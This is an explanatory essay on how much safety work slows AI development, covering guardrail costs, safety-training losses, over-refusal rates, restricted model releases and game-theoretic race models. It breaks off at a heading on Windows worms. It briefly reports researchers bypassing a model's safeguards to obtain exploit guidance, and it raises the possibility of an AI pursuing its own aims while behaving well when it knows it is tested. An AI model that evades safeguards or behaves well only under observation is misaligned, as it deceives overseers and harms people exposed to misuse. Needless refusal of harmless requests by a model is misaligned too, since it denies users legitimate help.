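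Other designs cost more to run. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that a query guarded by ECSO, which can call the main model up to four times per request, typically costs 1.1 to 2.3 times as much as an unguarded one. In one test on a Gemini model, a guardrail called SAGE was cheaper than ECSO but refused 76% to 100% of harmless requests. A low computing cost means little unless the developer also reports how many harmless requests the guardrail refuses.

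The computing power needed to run Anthropic's filters hardly affects a race. A careful developer would need 1% more than its rival to answer the same number of requests, whereas a careful entrant that starts six months late may need several times its rival's resources to finish on the same day.

### What safety training does to reasoning

Filters leave the main model unchanged, but safety training alters it and can make it worse at other tasks. Researchers have studied this most closely in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer answers. They then tested it on mathematics and graduate-level science.

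The loss of accuracy depended on the training examples. When these contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, harmful answers fell from 60.4% of test questions to 0.8%, but average accuracy fell by 31 points. That left the model less accurate than before it was trained to reason. Training on SafeChain, a collection of examples with longer reasoning, lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions.

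SafeChain did much less damage to a DeepSeek model, which lost only one point on the science test. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, and Huang and colleagues suspected that a model loses less when the examples resemble its own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model with seven billion parameters in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model put three sets of safety examples into its own words, then trained it on the rewritten versions. Depending on the set, its accuracy was three to 30 points higher than after training on the original examples, but still at least nine points lower than before safety training.

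The loss can be much smaller. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argued that ordinary training changes far more of the model than it needs to. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. On three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, even the smallest possible correction made the model about as safe as full training did. Accuracy stayed close to the original, falling slightly on some tests and rising on others. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test the models against people trying to trick them, a problem they leave to other defences.

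Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, looked at reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and the training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer in the group is unsafe, the training has nothing to favour. When the model answers safely with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* answers contains both safe and unsafe ones is

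1 − *p*<sup>*G*</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>

With *p* at 1% and eight answers in a group, the chance is only about 8%, so the model learns least from the requests it handles worst. Chen and colleagues supplied a safe answer for it to imitate and separately rewarded it for helping with harmless requests. Accuracy rose slightly on all four of their models. On one of them, Qwen3-8B, all seven of the other methods they compared also raised accuracy, so some of the gain there may have had little to do with their method.

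Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, dealt with the conflict between safety and reasoning directly. At each step of training, let *u* be the change that most improves safety and *v* the change that most improves reasoning. If the two point in partly opposite directions, so that *u*·*v* is negative, the method replaces *u* with

*u*′ = *u* − (*u*·*v* / |*v*|<sup>2</sup>) *v*

This removes the part of the safety change that would directly undo the reasoning. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, so Sun and colleagues still had to measure the result. They applied the method to models of several sizes, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

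| Study | Model | Average accuracy before safety training | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion parameters | 63.4% | 32.5% or 56.3%, depending on the examples |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | 57.8% | 18.5% to 40.7%; with reworded examples, 42.3% to 48.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Four models, 4 to 8 billion | 67.7% to 76.1% | 67.9% to 80.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% |
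| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | 671 billion, one test of general knowledge | 86.6% | 85.3% |

The studies used different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful. The large losses came from simple methods, and better methods avoided nearly all of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, comes to a similar conclusion from other evidence and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss is unavoidable.

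Safety training can make a model refuse harmless questions, a problem that customers would notice but accuracy tests can miss. Before safety training, the seven-billion-parameter model in Sun and colleagues' study refused about 5% of harmless questions in tests designed to catch needless refusals. Afterwards it refused 48%. Extra training on harmless questions brought this down to 22%, but also made the model slightly less safe.

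Most of these models are far smaller than a frontier model. DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's leading reasoning model when it was released in January 2025, but by late 2026 it was well behind the best systems. The experiments also add safety training to a finished model, whereas a large developer can plan safety and capability training together and may lose less ability. The results show that safety training doesn't have to cause a large loss of ability, but they can't show how much a frontier developer loses.

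### How long developers spend on testing

There is much less evidence on how much time safeguards take. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests, from months to days according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Both articles repeat the *Financial Times* report, which relied on eight people familiar with the matter.

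If the rest of a model's development took a year, six months of testing would add 50% to that time, while a week would add about 2%. Better automated tests might explain part of the drop in testing time at OpenAI, but the newspaper also reported that the tests had become less thorough, with fewer resources and less time for reducing risks (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The drop therefore doesn't prove that careful testing had become 25 times quicker, since a careless developer can also save time by testing less.

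The work on filters suggests what a very short test might miss. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's final system, an amount of work 50 people could do in a working week. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. An earlier version, which used only the exchange classifier, had a weakness that opened up every forbidden topic in the test. Finding it took 100 hours, more than two working weeks for one person. A company can hire more testers, but a few days may still be too short if one discovery depends on another.

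Safety training itself can be quick. Huang and colleagues needed only 10 to 15 minutes on eight powerful chips for each version of their 32-billion-parameter model. The work around it, such as collecting examples and checking repairs, takes most of the time. Anthropic ran its final filters on live traffic for a month to see how often they would refuse requests. Claude was already on sale, so this testing did not have to delay a new model by a month.

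### Restricted models and lost sales

Keeping a finished model from most customers is a more direct sacrifice. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. In June it limited Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations, which could use it to defend computer networks. It released the same underlying model to the public on June 9 as Claude Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards.

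The safeguards helped Anthropic sell the model more widely but made it less useful. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the filters to block some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch and expected the extra refusals to frustrate users. In the month before the launch, it also doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which presumably took them away from other work. Anthropic does not estimate how many sales it lost because of this margin.

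Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. The order barred access for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* confirms that the US Department of Commerce issued the order, and McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, gives national security as the reason.

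According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and shown how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the failure had not exposed Fable 5's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

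The suspension is therefore a poor measure of how much care costs a developer. A failure of Anthropic's safeguards triggered it, rather than a decision to hold the model back to finish a safety test. A developer that released an equally capable model with no safeguards might have given the government an even stronger reason to intervene. But care did put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because the new filter refuses more requests and the company gave up sales by restricting Mythos 5. McCann warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal, because the safeguards and terms of access had changed.

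Even if all 18 days counted as a cost of care, the loss would be about 5% of a year's sales of Fable 5, assuming steady demand. It could be smaller because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, which customers could use in the meantime. It could also be larger if businesses decided that a supplier whose best model might disappear overnight was too risky, since the 5% doesn't include sales lost after the 18 days.

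### Why cheap filters do not settle the 50% claim

Running a good filter now costs far less than it did in 2025, and the best training methods reduce the accuracy of small open models only slightly, if at all. Models still refuse some harmless requests in sensitive fields, and Anthropic chose to have Fable 5 refuse more of them than before. Developers also still lose sales when they restrict access. OpenAI reportedly spent less time on testing, but that doesn't show it needed less.

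None of this refutes Yudkowsky's claim that care adds at least 50% or two years to development time, whichever is less. A filter that takes 1% of a model's computing power may still have taken a long time to invent. Anthropic published the version that needs less computing power a year after the one that needs more. The company could sell its models while it improved the filters, because the early ones worked well enough. If a model had been too dangerous to release without the final version, part of that year would have been a delay.

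Anthropic's filters also solve an easier problem than the one Yudkowsky had in mind. They stop people from using a model in ways the developers have already recognised as harmful, and the developers can check whether an answer contains forbidden information. A far more capable system might be dangerous because of its own aims. Its plans might be too complicated for people to judge, and it might behave well in tests because it recognises that it is being tested. A probe that reads a model's internal calculations might help, but a good record against human attackers isn't evidence that the probe would catch such a system.

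Fable 5's safeguards failed within days of its release, and Anthropic had a new filter ready in less than three weeks. This quick repair supports releasing ordinary products before they are perfect, but Yudkowsky's estimate concerns systems whose first serious failure could be irreversible. The speed of the repair is little evidence of how long it would take to find such a weakness before release.

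A direct test would compare how long two evenly matched projects, one careful and one careless, took to build such a system. Nobody has built one, and few people would want to run the careless project.

Developers could still measure the delay on today's models. They could publish when each model first worked well enough to sell, when they released it, and the reasons for the gap. Two teams could also build the same limited product, such as the bill-paying assistant, with only one team required to make its version withstand forged invoices and hostile messages. The results would give a real figure for the delay on ordinary products, and repeating the exercise with more capable models would show whether the delay grows.

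## What race models and an experiment with human players show

The resource formula for the merchant drones assumed the careless rival's schedule was fixed. If the rival instead rushes to stay ahead, the careful developer has to decide again how much care it can take, and the rival may respond again. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, can be used to find where this process stops. At that point, called a Nash equilibrium, neither developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

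### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

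Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the winner. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Let *D* be the leader's lead in capability. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. Winning is then worth about *s* − *D* to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard gives up the race if

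*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing, which is *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. The laggard then gets 0.3 whether or not it overtakes. If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the laggard would get 0.5 by overtaking and 0.4 by staying behind, so it would overtake.

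If complete safety takes 12 months of extra work, a lead of 0.3 is worth 3.6 months. When enmity is 1, the leader spends exactly those 3.6 months on safety and the laggard spends nothing. When enmity is 0.5, the leader can spend 7.2 months, twice its lead, because the laggard also has something to lose and would spend up to 3.6 months itself. A careful developer can therefore take more care when its rival also takes some.

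Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If enmity is 1 and the teams know each other's capabilities, the risk is 67% with two teams. It rises to 83% with five, because the best two are usually closer together. Halving the enmity reduces the two-team risk to 42%.

In one model, knowledge can make the race more dangerous, which surprised the researchers. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the risk of disaster is 33%, and if both know everything it is 42%. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting a precaution would change the result, and it would bear the extra risk even if it was going to win anyway.

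No developer in this model is careful on principle, and Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss a leader that insists on complete safety, but their rules imply what would happen to it. If its lead were 0.3, the laggard could win with a safety level just below 0.7, and in both examples it would. The careful leader would lose, but because its rival could win without taking a larger risk, the chance of disaster would be about 30%, compared with 70% or 40% when the leader cuts its precautions to win.

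That result assumes a rival who understands the danger and takes as many precautions as it can while still winning. Topaz, from the drone example, would skip the precautions whatever anyone else did, so a careful developer who refused to hurry would just lose the market to him.

Reducing enmity should make the race safer, and companies could do this by sharing the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge by every company to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The loser then has less to envy, and the winner has less reason to gamble. Let *t* be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let *d* be how bad the companies consider the donations, on the same scale as enmity. The pledge multiplies enmity by

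(1 − *t*) / (1 − *td*)

Suppose two companies with an enmity of 1 pledge 80% of the prize to causes they like fairly well, with *d* at 0.4. Their effective enmity falls to 0.29, and a company leading by 0.3 can now choose complete safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.68, although it gives most of the prize away, and the loser's rises from 0 to 0.48. Bova and colleagues require every competitor to join before the pledge takes effect, so that nobody gains by staying out. They also recognise that a company with a huge windfall might be powerful enough to break its promise.

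Both calculations assume that the best score always wins and that each team chooses its safety level only once. Real developers are uncertain about their rivals, can be lucky, and can change their minds during the race. It would also be hard to put a number on enmity or to know what complete safety requires. The formula is useful mainly for showing that a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead and how much its rival minds losing.

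### When carelessness pays and other firms copy it

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, a disaster ruins everyone. But many product failures mostly hurt the firm responsible and its customers, as a theft from Topaz's drones would. In a race model built by The Anh Han of Teesside University and colleagues, only the careless team loses its winnings. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) restates and extends that model.

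In this model, two teams compete for a prize. A team that ignores safety works *s* times as fast as a safe one, but loses everything with probability *p*. Teams also earn small profits from interim products, which hardly matter if the prize is near and very large. In the simulations of a short race, for example, the prize is worth 100 a round and the market for interim products only four.

Without the interim profits, and with the prize set at 1 for each round that a safe team would need, the average payoffs per round are:

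| A team that plays | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | *s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*)/2 |

Two safe teams share the prize. An unsafe team beats a safe one and finishes sooner, so its prize is worth *s* times as much per round. Two unsafe teams also finish sooner, but they share the prize and each may lose its half.

Both teams do better when both are safe if 1/2 is greater than *s*(1 − *p*)/2, which means *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. Whether carelessness spreads is a different matter. Firms in this model tend to copy others that are doing better, so Han and colleagues ask which choice pays more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The unsafe choice pays more if

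*s*(1 − *p*) + *s*(1 − *p*)/2 > 1/2 + 0, which means *p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*)

Unsafe development therefore spreads, although everyone would do better if everyone were safe, when

1 − 1/*s* < *p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*)

Cimpeanu and colleagues give the same limits. If ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the range of risk runs from about 0.33 to 0.78. Teams earn more by being careless when the risk is below this range, and carelessness is too risky to spread when the risk is above it.

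The range contains two different problems, divided at *p* = 1 − 1/(2*s*), which is about 0.67 when *s* is 1.5. With *s* at 1.5 and *p* at 0.5, a team gains by being unsafe whatever its rival does. It gets 0.75 instead of 0.5 against a safe rival, and 0.375 instead of 0 against an unsafe one. A promise to be careful is worthless here unless somebody enforces it. If *p* is 0.7, a team facing a safe rival gets only 0.45 by being unsafe, so it prefers to stay safe too. Carelessness can still spread because a safe team gets nothing against an unsafe rival, and neither team can be sure what the other will do. Credible assurances might be enough to solve this second problem.

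The zero in the table is a very harsh assumption for the careful team, which receives none of the prize even if the careless winner fails and loses everything. In many markets, the careful team would inherit the customers. If it received the whole prize whenever the careless team failed, its payoff against a careless rival would be *p* instead of 0. Carelessness would then spread only when *p* was below (3*s* − 1)/(3*s* + 2), which is about 0.54 when *s* is 1.5. The dangerous range would shrink from 0.33–0.78 to 0.33–0.54. A careful developer that can survive until its rival fails is therefore in a much better position than the original model implies.

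"Everyone" in these comparisons means the developers. The payoffs leave out harm to customers and bystanders, so the public might prefer safe development at risks well below 0.33.

When the prize is more distant, the profits from each round matter most, and the risk is low, firms may instead take more precautions than would be best for them as a group. A regulator that pushed for still more care would then make the firms worse off.

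The original model also assumes that every firm competes equally with every other firm. Cimpeanu and colleagues put the firms in networks instead. A regular grid, in which every firm had the same number of competitors, made almost no difference. When a few firms had many more connections than the rest, unsafe development became less common in almost every case they tried. They conclude that regulators might influence the whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected firms. This conclusion comes from simulated firms that copy their neighbours, and large AI companies may not behave the same way.

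### One lab's restraint compared with a common rule

Calendar time matters to a company deciding whether to delay a model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a final stretch of development, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among capability research, safety research and serving customers.

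In the main scenario, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised the labs' combined payoff would cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power, nearly a halt. This would extend the time to finish to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe to 6%. If the rule could delay the labs by no more than 12 months, the best result would be 30 months and a 47% probability of catastrophe.

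Racing labs go faster than they would under the common rule for two reasons. First, a catastrophe would destroy the prospects of all three labs, but each lab counts only its own loss. Second, finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, while a rule that delays every lab equally doesn't change those chances. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.083, compared with 0.0025 under the common rule.

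Slowing down a little costs a lab less than one might expect. If a lab uses *x*% of its computing power for capability research, it finishes after *T* months, where

2<sup>*T*/12</sup> = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2<sup>18/12</sup> − 1)

When *x* is 50, *T* is 18 months. Halving the share to 25% raises *T* only to 22.1 months. Gan assumes that research has diminishing returns, so half the computing power still produces about 71% of the speed. That alone would raise *T* to 25.5 months. But the lab's computing power also keeps growing, so a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches the later, harder steps.

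The lab's chance of winning also falls only a little. In Gan's scenario, if a lab halves its research while the other two carry on as before, it finishes about four months late, and its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 27%. Each month of delay multiplies each rival's odds of beating it by about 1.08.

This restraint achieves very little. If one lab cuts its research to 25% and the other two stay at 50%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 72%. If a common rule cuts all three labs' research to 25%, the probability falls to 66%, about three times the reduction, and each lab keeps its one-in-three chance of the prize.

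Gan also calculates how the rivals respond to larger cuts:

| Share of computing power the restrained lab uses for research | Rivals' share, down from 50% | Probability of catastrophe if only one lab is restrained | Probability if every lab uses the restrained lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one lab slows down, its rivals slow down somewhat too, because they have less to gain from speed once that lab has fallen too far behind to be a serious competitor. But even a lab that almost stops its research achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring, and it has little more than a 1% chance of winning the prize.

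These results depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing labs would use 50% of their computing power for research, then set the strength of competition to make them choose that share. The model therefore shows how much a common rule would slow labs if the assumptions are right, but it doesn't explain how fast real labs race.

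Some results change a lot with the assumptions. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. With only two labs, racing is slower even without a rule. Each lab puts 11% of its computing power into research, and the period lasts almost 28 months. If the last stretch would take less than about 13 months at full speed, 50% is not a stable choice, however strong the competition.

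Gan leaves out the money labs earn from customers. A real lab that moved computing power from research to customers could sell more of its existing service while it waited, so a lab may lose less by holding back than the table implies, but buyers might leave for a rival with a better model. Gan also keeps safety research at 5% of computing power in the main scenario. When he requires every lab to spend 25%, they put more computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. He expects the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on audits that doesn't restrict speed, to have a similarly limited effect.

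Publishing research would also slow the race. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately shared every discovery about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. MIRI recommended secrecy instead, but it was advising a group that hoped to use its own lead, while Gan's proposal removes everyone's lead. The proposal would fail if some labs held discoveries back, and publication would also help foreign competitors.

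### When two firms can keep each other to a slower pace

The labs in Gan's model choose a research share at the start and never change it, so they can't punish a rival that speeds up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, anywhere from pausing (speed 0) to racing (speed 1). A safety threshold, which represents progress in making AI safe, rises at a constant speed *g* below 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm goes above it, a disaster could happen at any time and end both firms' profits.

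A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's, and *α* is larger than *β*. The firms can race forever, or they can pace themselves by staying level with the safety threshold. If the risk of disaster above the threshold is constant at *λ*, there are three possibilities:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a slower pace.
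- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may settle into either racing or pacing.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can sustain pacing, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

Racing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and neither will stop for a risk smaller than that. If a firm expects its rival to race, slowing down alone would reduce its profit growth by (1 − *g*)*α*, so it will slow down only for a larger risk. At intermediate levels of risk, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

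Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier, because the firms give up less by waiting for it. Let *α* be 2 and *β* be 1. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and a risk of 0.3 is too small to stop the race. If safety advances at 90% of the maximum, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same risk makes pacing sustainable and rules out constant racing. Patience also helps if the risk grows as the firms move further above the threshold, because a patient firm gives more weight to dangers late in the race.

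A firm that starts ahead has to give up its lead to reach this slower pace. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the laggard races until it catches up, while the leader either waits immediately or races a little further before waiting. If the leader is already too far above the safety threshold, it races on because waiting would take too long. This result counts against a careful developer's hope of staying in front while persuading others to slow down.

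If the leader makes a sacrifice, its rival also has to cooperate. In one example, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows down in return. The leader earns only 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, yet that loss is enough for a profit-maximising firm to reject the slowdown.

Firms can sustain a slower pace by threatening to race. Both go slowly until one speeds up, and from then on both race. The threat works badly if a firm can hide its progress. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees each advance only after a delay of *L*. A firm that secretly races can build up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before anyone responds. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5), that lead is worth three months of full-speed work.

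If the risk is very low, no amount of openness will help the firms keep to a slower pace. At intermediate levels of risk, they can do so only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten it by reporting on models before release. If the risk is high enough, the firms can keep to a slower pace even with a long delay.

Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance reduced risk, while Fudenberg and Koh want rivals to know more about each other. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can use the information only to work out how much risk they need to take to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond later, so they can also use it to catch cheating, which gives their rivals a reason not to cheat.

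Openness may matter more the longer a slowdown lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause agreed between two countries, one of them six months ahead. If only the leader pauses, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, a figure Gan takes from the same AI Futures Project example. Catching up takes longer than the original lead because about 81% of the follower's progress at first comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

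If both countries pause but keep adding computing power, a secret project could close the gap in less and less time, and after two years it would need less than six months. That leaves the other country less time to notice and respond, so inspections have to become stricter and more expensive. In Gan's example, an agreement is worth its cost for almost 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on invented costs and values, but growing computing power is likely to cause the same difficulty for companies that agree to pause.

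In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. Neither firm can become safer by hiring more testers or building better safeguards, so the only way to be careful is to wait. The model helps answer whether two firms can both slow down, but it can't show whether a developer that spends heavily on safety could beat one that spends nothing.

### An experiment with human players

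People under pressure may not calculate the way the players in these models do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play an AI race game for money. They analysed the choices of 338 participants from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies. Each participant played a company competing against one other.

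In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. A player who chose unsafe earned 2.4 units against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, while a player who chose safe earned 1 against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, which the players split if they were level.

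A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. A player in the 60% group who chose unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Each player could see the other's previous choice, position, earnings and risk.

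Before the experiment, the team predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They later added the 10% group to see whether a much lower risk would make a clearer difference. They had also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, but it didn't.

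The size of the prize may help explain why even a maximum risk of 90% didn't deter players. In a nine-round race between two players who always choose safe, each earns 59 units. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 units. In the highest-risk group, that choice carries only a 10% chance of losing those earnings, so the expected payoff is about 99 units. A single unsafe choice was therefore very profitable against a safe opponent, although two players who always chose unsafe would probably lose everything.

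Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices people made after the first round. The opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of a participant's next choice. When the players were level and the participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised by about 84% the odds that the participant would play unsafe next, which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. People whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

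The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. That result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out people's first choices (*p* = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates instead link being further ahead with slightly more unsafe play. It is safer to conclude that people copied careless opponents than that falling behind made them careless.

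Even the stronger pattern came from a search through the data after the original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm it. The analysis also can't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because both depended on what had happened earlier in the race. A participant with a few units at stake is not much like a company board, which has investors, lawyers and a reputation to protect.

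The setbacks hurt only the player who had them, as in Han's earlier model. People might have been more careful if their choices could have ruined their opponent too, or less careful if the damage had fallen on somebody else. Every group faced the same kind of competition, so the experiment can't show how much safer people would have been without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing ways to reduce the pressure, including binding commitments and a coordinated slowdown. Such a test could compare a group where only one player promises to go slowly with a group where a rule requires both to.

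## Microsoft Windows: winning the market first and paying for security later

In Han's race model, a careless winner can lose everything when its product fails, but Microsoft kept its customers after its product failed badly. During the 1990s it sold versions of Windows, its operating system for personal computers, with weak security or almost none. A US federal court found in 1999 that Microsoft had held more than 90% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs every year for a decade. In 2001, worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) spread through its software around the world. Microsoft then halted work on Windows for about two months to look for flaws, but by then it had already won the market. Windows still runs on most desktop computers.

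### Why it paid to ship early

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that a company in Microsoft's position had good economic reasons to neglect security. His argument starts with the network effect. People want the operating system with the most programs, and programmers write for the system with the most users. When programmers came to believe the PC would outsell Apple's Mac, they wrote for the PC first, which gave customers another reason to buy one. This squeezed the Mac out of most markets.

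Software is also cheap to copy. A program may cost millions of dollars to develop, but a company that gets ahead can then supply everyone without building another factory.

Customers then face switching costs, because a business that uses Windows has bought programs for it and trained its staff on it. Anderson cites a result from economic theory that the value of a company's customer base should equal the total cost of moving those customers to a competitor. If 1,000 customers would each have to spend $500 to switch, they are worth $500,000 to the company.

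All of this makes it very valuable to win customers early. A careful rival might still attract buyers with a safer product, but most buyers can't tell which product is safer, as with the bill-paying assistants. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $1,000. For the same reason, a software company that spends a year on security has trouble recovering the cost.

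Anderson concludes that the approach of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is rational in many such markets, although cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

Strong security would also have made Windows less attractive to programmers. Windows 95 and 98 had little security. Windows NT, the version for businesses, could limit what each program did, but most programs ran with an administrator's full powers, so the limits often made no difference. If Microsoft had enforced the limits, programmers would have had more work, and some might have written for another system. A more secure operating system can therefore fall behind before any customer compares its security with a rival's.

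### Why a large market favours fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents a formal model of a company that can release a program early and repair it afterwards. Its main assumption is that a patch, a small update that corrects a fault, costs about the same to produce however many customers need it. In the model, a larger market gives the company more reason to release early with more bugs and patch them later.

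A simplified calculation, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose that releasing now instead of finishing the tests earns an extra *m* dollars from each of *N* customers, and that writing the patch costs *K* dollars. Releasing early pays if

*mN* > *K*

If *m* is $2 and *K* is $5 million, early release pays once the company has more than 2.5 million customers. A car maker would have to repair every car at a cost of *r* dollars each, so early release pays when *mN* > *rN*, or *m* > *r*, regardless of the number of customers. The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* draws the same contrast with physical goods.

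Arora and colleagues found that when two companies compete, the one offering customers more value always releases its product earlier than a monopolist would. The product has more bugs at first, but the company also spends more on patches.

In the model, a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, presumably because customers gain from using a program sooner and the monopolist can't charge them for all of that gain. But a worm also harms people who never bought the program, and counting their losses would strengthen the case for a later release.

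### The worms and the halt

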